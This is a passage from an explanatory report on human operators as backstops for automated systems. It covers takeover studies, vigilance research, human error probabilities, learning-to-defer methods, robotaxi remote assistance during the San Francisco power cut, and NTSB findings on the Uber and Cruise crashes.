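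Data from real roads also suggest that the first seconds after a takeover are the most dangerous. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. After reviewing the recordings, Wang and Zhou kept the 6,206 in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

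The handover may not have caused the loss of margin. Drivers tend to intervene when a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so some narrowing would happen anyway. Many of the recordings also come from volunteers who use an open-source driving system and may not be typical drivers. Even so, drivers need some protection while the braking builds up, and an automatic brake that switches off when they first touch the pedal would not protect them when the danger is greatest.

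### What the experiments leave out

In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue that having drivers wait for a warning in a simulator is unlike real automated driving. They report that 96% of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection used a simulator, and that a takeover request preceded 93% of the measured times. On American roads, however, humans initiated three quarters of 159,840 recorded disengagements by test vehicles, usually before the automation had detected a problem.

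They also question the standard scenario, in which a car warns its driver 7 seconds before it reaches an obstacle. At 120 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle from 233 metres away. A car that can do this reliably could presumably brake by itself, so it is not clear why it should hand a potentially lethal situation to a driver who is reading. The dangerous case is the silent failure, in which the system detects nothing and does not ask the driver to take over. Researchers have studied this case much less.

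The participants were also less tired than real drivers would be. Half the experiments for which de Winter and colleagues found a duration lasted 36 minutes or less, including practice, which leaves little time to get drowsy. Some of their colleagues objected that takeover studies examine much more than reaction times, including eye movements, warning designs and the complexity of the traffic. De Winter and colleagues reply that nearly all of these are variations on the same scenario. They concede that a longer warning is realistic when the car's map shows a motorway exit or roadworks ahead.

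Given their criticism, the 2.72-second figure is useful only as a rough measure of how quickly a rested person reacts to a working warning in an experiment about warnings. Test drivers paid to watch the road can react faster, averaging 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Neither figure applies to the factory's operator if the classifier confidently returns "no person", because the operator then gets no alert to react to.

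### Watching a system that nearly always works

Suppose the owner asks the operator to watch the live camera image and press the stop button whenever the classifier misses someone. At a miss rate of one in 1,000, the classifier misses someone about once every 20 days. If the supplier cuts the miss rate tenfold, the operator has to step in less often, but is also less likely to be paying attention when a miss occurs.

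The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from process plants and aircraft. A designer who automates a task because people do it badly still leaves a person to check that the automation is working. She noted that research on vigilance shows that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for much more than half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm has failed.

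Operators can also become complacent. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which people monitored automation while doing other work. Participants missed more of the automation's failures when their manual tasks competed for attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The paper explains complacency mostly as a way of dividing limited attention. An operator who has watched the classifier get 10,000 images right has good reason to attend to other tasks, and may then miss the first image it gets wrong.

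A test-track study suggests that drivers can watch the road and still fail to take over in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports on three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A separate analysis of 76 drivers in this scenario found that the only drivers who crashed were those with high trust in the system, and that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded.

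This result seriously weakens any safety argument that assumes an attentive operator will step in when the system fails. The owner can use a camera to check that the operator is facing the screen, but it is much harder to check that the operator has understood that the vehicle won't stop by itself.

People also lose skills that they rarely use. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who takes over only when something has gone wrong needs more skill than usual but gets the least practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this applies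 elsewhere, an operator who drives the factory vehicle by joystick twice a year may still steer it adequately but misjudge what is wrong with it.

Finally, the person may not know which mode the machine is in. Researchers have observed drivers of partly automated cars who believed the automation was on when it was off. The factory could have the same problem if the operator's joystick works only after somebody presses "manual". An operator who forgets this in an emergency will lose time pushing a joystick that does nothing. If the stop button works in every mode, the operator can at least stop the machine without knowing which mode it is in.

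### Putting a number on the operator

To include a person in a safety calculation, engineers use a human error probability, the chance that the person fails to do a stated task correctly when it is needed. It is the human equivalent of equipment pfd, but it depends heavily on how much time the person has. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for nuclear plants, gives these values for a control-room crew diagnosing a single abnormal event.

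| Time since the first clear signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |

The numbers come largely from expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann attach wide margins of uncertainty to them. Even so, the first row clearly assumes no response within one minute to a problem that the crew must first diagnose. Drivers respond within seconds because braking for a visible obstacle takes little diagnosis. A remote operator who has to identify a blurred shape falls somewhere between the crew and the driver.

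Chemical plants use a simpler figure, usually a pfd of 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the pfd of each, so the operator reduces the accident rate by a factor of ten. Guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, allows this value only if the alarm is clear and does not depend on the equipment whose failure it reports, the response is simple and written down, and the operator has enough time, commonly at least 10 minutes. The 0.1 also has to cover failures of the alarm and the valve, so a badly maintained alarm can account for all of it even if the operator makes no mistakes.

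Nuclear designers are stricter about time. A common rule, in Britain and elsewhere, requires the plant to stay safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without any operator action. By the handbook's figures, a crew would very probably have diagnosed the fault by then. The rule protects against a wrong diagnosis and gives operators time to think before acting.

The factory vehicle's operator may have time to respond to a slowly overheating battery, but not to a person in the aisle. When a person is in the aisle, the operator has only seconds to react and so gets no credit for reducing risk. With a remote stop button but no scanner, the vehicle's pfd is therefore no better than the camera channel's. For the battery, suppose the fleet has one overheating event every two years, and the temperature alarm sounds 20 minutes before a fire could start. An operator with a pfd of 0.1 reduces the expected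 rate to one fire in 20 years. A hard-wired cut-off with a pfd of 0.01 would reduce it further, to one in 2,000 years, provided it fails independently of the alarm and the operator.

Adding a second operator does less than the multiplication suggests. If one operator fails with probability $p$ and a colleague in the same room tends to follow the first one's judgement, Swain and Guttmann suggest that, once the first has failed, the colleague fails with probability

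$$\frac{1+p}{2}.$$

This is their value for high dependence between two people. With $p = 0.1$, the colleague fails 55% of the time when the first operator does, so both fail on 5.5% of demands instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Separately written programs have the same problem, but operators can also persuade each other to make the same mistake.

The operator's pfd of 0.1 is a convention that rests on a procedure, not a demonstrated bound on failure. The owner can test it with unannounced drills. Showing with 95% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 0.1 takes 29 drills without a failure, or about seven months at one a week. Showing 0.01 would take 299 drills, or nearly six years. Frequent drills also make alarms less rare, so operators may perform better during the test than they would if the drills stopped. The simplest solution is to continue the drills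 for as long as the safety case relies on the operator.

### What makes people faster

Based on Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, three inexpensive changes should each save about a second or more: a sound or vibration alert, a practice takeover, and a fixed screen in place of a handheld device. Drivers who could anticipate the takeover request were 0.54 seconds faster. These gains came from separate comparisons, so designers can't add them up.

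Graded warnings help with drivers who don't respond at first. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which the driver may sleep with the seat reclined. When the car needs the driver, it raises the seat, displays a message and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounds every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5. If the 30 seconds run out, the car comes to a standstill. This stop matters most for safety because it does not depend on whether the warnings worked.

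Driver monitoring is meant to detect an unready driver before a takeover is needed, usually with a camera that tracks the eyes and head. The review *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* lists distraction, drowsiness, fatigue, anger and frustration among the states that can impair a takeover. In one condition of a study by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for 10 seconds, and came back on a minute later. By the third time, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. Only one was inattentive enough to trigger all nine possible switches.

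The method changes behaviour, but it gives drivers control when they are least ready for it. Over the next minute, their gaze wandered more and their steering was less steady than after a switch on a fixed schedule. A warning, followed by an automatic stop if the driver still doesn't look up, would avoid handing control to an unready driver. An eye tracker would not have helped the drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

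A loud alert might cut the time the factory operator takes to notice a problem from 2 seconds to 1, and drills might cut the time to understand it from 4 seconds to 2. The required distance would then fall from 35 metres to about 24. This improvement is worthwhile for a slow hazard, but the distance is still more than six times what the scanner needs.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Supporters of human operators, however, point out that a fixed rule covers only what its designers thought of. A person can make sense of a burst pipe, a forklift on fire or a colleague waving both arms without a specification for any of them. The road data give this argument some support. Safety drivers usually acted before their test vehicles did. Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to intervene while the automation was still on. Takeovers were more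 likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead in a way a human driver would probably not have allowed.

Not all of these interventions prevented accidents, since a driver may take over out of caution or discomfort. Records of takeovers also leave out the occasions when a driver should have intervened and didn't. Still, people probably contribute something, and designers can rarely do without them. As Bainbridge observed, the tasks left to the operator are the ones the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest, and operators need time to do them well.

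The automatic part of the system can give the operator the time they need. Once the scanner has stopped the factory vehicle, the operator can take a minute to find out that the shape in the aisle is a colleague who has fainted.

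## What does a human add when the classifier refers its doubtful cases?

A factory vehicle that has stopped with its power off can wait for an answer. If the classifier refers an image of a grey shape beside a rack, the operator can spend 30 seconds on it, switch to another camera or ask a colleague to go and look. Reaction time matters much less than when a driver has to take over from an automated car on the road. The operator's value depends on how often their answers are right and on whether anybody is free to answer.

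Other industries use similar arrangements. At many airports, a machine scans hold baggage for explosives and diverts suspect bags, which wait while a screener studies the images. A camera system on a production line can set doubtful parts aside for an inspector. An operator must also decide how to respond to a plant alarm, but the process often keeps running in the meantime, so the operator has time to think only if it changes slowly.

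### How good does the operator have to be?

In the earlier example, the classifier referred 800 of 10,000 encounters with a person in the vehicle's path, including 70 that it would have mislabelled. The calculations were based on an operator who never errs. A real operator can miss the person in any of the 800 images, including the 730 that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

| Operator's miss rate | Misses among the 800 referred | Total misses, with the classifier's 30 | Pfd |
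|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 8 | 38 | 0.0038 |
| 7% | 56 | 86 | 0.0086 |
| 8.75% | 70 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 240 | 270 | 0.027 |

Without referral, the classifier would have missed 100 people. Referrals therefore make the factory safer only if the operator misses fewer than 8.75% of the people in the referred images. The owner should also keep the scanner active after the operator releases a vehicle, so that a mistaken release does not remove the last protection.

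### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, regardless of how well the operator handles that kind of case. Learning to defer takes the operator's ability into account. Engineers train the system on cases that have both a true label and a human's answer, so it can learn where the human is more likely than the classifier to be right.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In simplified notation, let $h(x_i)$ be the classifier's label for case $i$, $m_i$ the human's answer and $y_i$ the true label. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the classifier and the referral rule that together minimise

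$$\sum_i \Big[(1-r_i)\,\ell(y_i,h(x_i)) + r_i\,\ell(y_i,m_i) + c\,r_i\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong answer and $c$ is the cost of the human's time. If the human's expected loss is the same for every case, this reduces to ordinary rejection.

Suppose the factory's classifier is unsure about 1,000 images, and the operator has time for only half of them. The numbers are illustrative.

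| Type of image | Images | Classifier right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim shapes that may be coats | 500 | 60% | 65% |
| People in unusual clothing | 500 | 75% | 98% |

A confidence threshold would refer the dim shapes, because the classifier is less sure of them. The operator would get 175 of these wrong and the classifier would get 125 of the others wrong, for a total of 300 errors. Referring the images of unusual clothing instead would leave 210 errors, because the operator helps most with those.

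Training is difficult because $r_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, which leaves the usual methods no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the network one more output, "refer", alongside the labels. If $p$ stands for the softmax score of each output, the loss for a case is

$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{refer}}(x).$$

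The first term rewards the network for the true label. The second rewards it for "refer", but only if the human was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's output ends up proportional to that label's probability, and the "refer" output to the probability that the human is right. The system refers a case when "refer" is the largest output. Ignoring the cost of the human's time, this is the best possible rule:

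$$P(m=y \mid x) \ge \max_y \eta_y(x).$$

Researchers later found problems with this approach. The network estimates the human's chance of being right as $p_{\text{refer}}/(1-p_{\text{refer}})$, which gives an impossible probability of 1.5 when $p_{\text{refer}}$ is 0.6. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) avoids such values by estimating that chance with a separate yes-or-no output. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding a good classifier and referral rule together is computationally hard even for simple linear models. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) presents a system that adapts to a new operator from a small sample of their answers, so engineers do not have to retrain it when staff change.

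Much of this research uses simulated humans, whose mistakes follow a rule that the researchers wrote. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) instead used records of real decisions. On past breast-screening cases from Britain, its system produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading by clinicians, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for the clinicians. This is strong evidence that the right division of cases between machine and clinician exists. But the clinicians had read those images in the ordinary way, and people may behave differently when a machine sends them only the difficult cases.

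A jointly trained classifier may also become poor at the cases it refers, because the training objective gives no weight to its errors on them. When operators are overloaded, the vehicle should stay stopped, because lowering the threshold to reduce the queue would make the classifier answer those same cases.

### Robots that call for help

A robot can also refer a situation to a human in the middle of a task. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues describe a robot that learns by imitating a human and calls that human when it reaches a novel or risky state. They treat a state as novel if the control policies in an ensemble disagree about what to do. A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current state, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. A robot about to drop a part may be in a familiar state, so the novelty test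 alone would miss the danger.

The thresholds depend on how much of the human's time the robot may use. If the owner wants the robot to ask for help in about 1% of states, the method sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. When the robot asks for help, the human operates it remotely until the risk is low and the robot's intended actions are close to the human's. The condition for returning control is stricter than the condition for asking for help, for the same reason as in a Simplex design.

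In one study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while doing a task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the participants' performance on their own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. People seem more able to help when needed if they get fewer unnecessary interruptions, although ten participants is a small sample. The budget limits the number of calls only while conditions resemble the earlier ones. If the lighting changes, far more than 1% of states may exceed the thresholds, and the method does not limit how many dangerous states it overlooks.

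### Rare targets and misleading suggestions

People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

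Referral can help here, because the referred images should show people more often than the camera's images as a whole. But a threshold as cautious as the earlier 0.0001 reduces this benefit, because the classifier then refers many images that almost certainly show an empty aisle. If one referred image in 100 contains a person and the operator does no better than the volunteers, the referrals would raise the vehicle's pfd from 0.01 to 0.027. A person standing in front of a stopped vehicle is probably easier to see than a tool in a crowded bag, so the 0.027 figure illustrates a possible risk rather than predicting the actual pfd.

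Airports project images of fake threats into real baggage scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many of these threats they miss. The factory could similarly mix in old images with known answers. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback reduced later misses, whereas several other remedies had failed.

Inspectors also reject good items. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) reports a test in which inspectors of nuclear weapons parts rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the acceptable ones. In a factory aisle, an operator who wrongly answers "person" only delays a delivery, but operators who see that most of their stops were unnecessary may start to answer "no person" too readily.

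The classifier's suggestion can mislead the operator. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. This influence is especially harmful in referral, because the classifier refers the cases on which its suggestions are least reliable.

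*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tests this with wildlife photographs that a classifier had referred. People were more accurate when they knew that the classifier had referred the image but did not see its prediction. The factory's screen should therefore show the image and the question "Is anyone in the aisle?", but not the classifier's prediction of "no person, 55%".

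The broadest evidence on combining humans and AI is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did better than humans alone but worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. It showed losses on tasks that involved choosing between options and gains on tasks that involved creating something.

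These experiments do not settle whether referral helps, because in nearly all of them a human saw the AI's output and made every final decision, whereas a referral system gives the human only some of the cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared the two approaches using online fact-checkers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. Unlike Bondi and colleagues, they found no harm in showing the prediction on referred cases, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how much people trust the machine. Hiding the label is the safer default for the factory, which loses nothing by doing so.

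### Cases that are hard for both

If an image is ambiguous, like the coat in poor light, the operator has to guess too. Humans add most on novel inputs, such as the worker in a reflective suit, whom an operator recognises at once. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest sending inputs with rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the classifier's confidence.

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that image classifiers of the time mostly made the same errors as one another, but their errors overlapped with those of humans only slightly more than chance would predict. That makes a human a more promising second channel than another neural network. But a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and colleagues found that training on much larger datasets often made the networks' errors more like those of humans. If this trend has continued, a human operator may be able to correct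 fewer of a modern classifier's errors. Neither study was restricted to the images that a classifier would refer.

For ambiguous images, the operator needs more information than the classifier had. A second camera angle, a lamp on the vehicle or a few more seconds of video may show what the shape is. If not, somebody can walk over and look. The operator should also have a third answer, "cannot tell", which keeps the vehicle stopped, because otherwise the operator would have to guess in the cases where guesses are least reliable.

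### How many operators?

Suppose the factory has forty vehicles, each of which refers 6 cases an hour, and an operator needs 30 seconds for each. The work comes to

$$40 \times 6 \times 30\text{ s} = 7{,}200\text{ s}$$

in every hour, or enough to keep two operators busy. Two are not really enough, because requests come in clusters. If they arrive at random and the handling times vary, a vehicle waits nearly a minute on average before one of two operators gets to it. With three operators, the average wait is about 8 seconds.

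Suppose smoke from a welding bay drifts through the hall and every vehicle refers five times as many cases. Forty moving vehicles would send 1,200 requests an hour, enough work for ten operators, but the three on duty can answer only 360. A stopped vehicle sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when about 12 vehicles are moving and 28 are standing still. Each request then waits about four minutes.

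An owner who looks only at the average number of requests would never hire ten operators, and it is hard to justify paying seven people who are needed only when there is smoke. Most of the alternatives reduce the number of requests. The vehicles could drive at 0.5 m/s in smoke, one answer could apply to every vehicle in the same aisle, or the owner could take half the fleet out of service.

Process plants have the same problem with alarms, because one burst pipe can set off dozens of them. Under ISA-18.2, a standard for managing alarms, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator is a flood. The factory's three operators would each get about 13 requests in ten minutes on a normal day, although a question about a picture usually takes less thought than a plant alarm.

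### Remote assistance for robotaxis

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles from a distance. The replies describe remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself, and remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets humans advise its trucks but not drive them. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, also limits humans to giving advice, which the car can reject. It built a tool that could let an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

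Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, compared with one for every 13 in the factory with three operators. Not all the vehicles are on the road at once, so each agent covers fewer than 43. Waymo also reports over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

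These figures do not show how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's letter describes interactions that typically last seconds, and most requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Without that number, outsiders cannot repeat the factory's staffing calculation for a robotaxi fleet.

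The companies rely on the vehicle to reject bad advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows where this fails. According to the US accident investigator's preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

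The car was in a safe state until it acted on the human's answer. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not classify with confidence. In such cases, the system needs another check. For example, it could require a second agent to confirm the answer before the car passes anything that might be a school bus, since waiting another half minute behind a bus does little harm.

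Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. In its March 2026 letter, it told the senator that staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Driving slowly reduces the damage from a mistake but does not prevent one. Electrek (2026) describes two crashes in which a remote operator took over after the safety monitor in the car had asked for help. In July 2025, an operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla later reported a third crash with a remote operator driving, in Houston. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these three crashes because there is no published count of remote drives.

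Message delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo's messages take a median of 150 milliseconds to or from its American centres and 250 milliseconds to or from those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When a stopped car is waiting for advice, a quarter of a second adds little to the seconds that the agent needs to look and decide, and a long queue would delay the car far more than either.

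### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

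Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent answered, because Waymo had designed them to wait for confirmation when they were uncertain. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

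Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time driving in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to move the remaining vehicles manually. Waymo points out that some stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals, so the total does not measure how many requests waited too long. The company did not publish the waiting times or the number of agents on duty that evening.

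This is the factory's smoke problem on a larger scale. One cause made hundreds of vehicles refer more cases, but the agents' capacity did not increase. Waiting was also less safe than in the factory. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and others had to swerve around them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) adds that some robotaxis blocked others. An agent who handles each car separately may not know which one has to move first.

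Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell all its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask for help less often. Both should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could raise a different question that the cars have not been prepared for. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff or reduce the number of available cars. Reducing the number of cars works even if no more staff can be found, provided the company acts before the queue forms.

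California updated its autonomous-vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 to set licensing and training requirements for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports. That limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a company could meet it while its cars' requests wait in a queue.

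## What have accidents and operating records shown?

Most of the failure rates given so far come from experiments, expert judgement or invented examples. Accident investigations show what happened when real backstops had to act, but most of them cover backstops that failed.

### Uber, March 2018

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. A test car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with a safety operator in the driver's seat, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software had labelled her as follows.

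| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
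| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It instead predicted her path from the new label, assuming that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that "other" objects would stay still. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that people would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after continuously labelling someone a pedestrian and measuring their movement.

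The system tracked an object at her position until the crash. A guard that followed positions without needing a label could in principle have predicted that the object was about to enter the car's lane.

Three backstops remained. The first was Uber's own emergency braking. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking, so the software delayed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In this crash, it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

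The one-second delay probably mattered less than the four seconds before it, when the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian and most of the chance to avoid the crash was lost. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it would have hit her at roughly 32 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been in the low 20s. These rough calculations ignore any lag in the brakes.

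The second backstop was Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling close to the 43 mph limit for which Volvo had designed pedestrian braking. However, when a British test centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

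The third backstop was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. Test drivers who are watching the road take an average of 1.14 seconds to react, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented it.

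The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and treated it as a typical result of complacency. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight. The company had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though its occasional checks over eleven months had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, because a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the car's behaviour.

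### What multiplication would have missed

Suppose an engineer had estimated the risk before the crash by multiplying failure rates. If, for illustration, the software fails to recognise one crossing pedestrian in 100 in time, and each of the three backstops fails one time in ten when needed, the engineer would estimate that the car hits one crossing pedestrian in 100,000.

In practice, Volvo's braking failed on every demand because it was off. Uber's braking was also certain to be inadequate when the software recognised a collision too late, because the design then withheld hard braking. That leaves the operator. If the operator fails as often as this one looked down, the estimate becomes

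$$0.01 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.34 = 0.0034,$$

which is 340 times higher. The 34% is only a rough stand-in for a failure probability, since a short glance may do no harm and a driver who is facing the road can still react too late.

The failures were linked because the rest of the design relied on the operator. Uber could hold back hard braking only because it expected the operator to brake, and without the second operator or Volvo's system, no other person or system could do so. This dependence belongs in $C$, the term in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for doubt that several layers share. Testing each layer separately would not have revealed it.

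The operating record was not much help either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. But the number of runs does not show how often the relevant situation, a person crossing away from a crosswalk, occurred or how often an operator had to brake. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it, so the company had reason to design for this case.

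Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to expect people to cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking on, put a second operator back in the car and monitored the driver's gaze during driving. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. A repair should work on the accident that prompted it, so this result is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar case. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

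### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the fallback of a driverless Cruise robotaxi harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver first hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which was in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its fallback then moved it forward again with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

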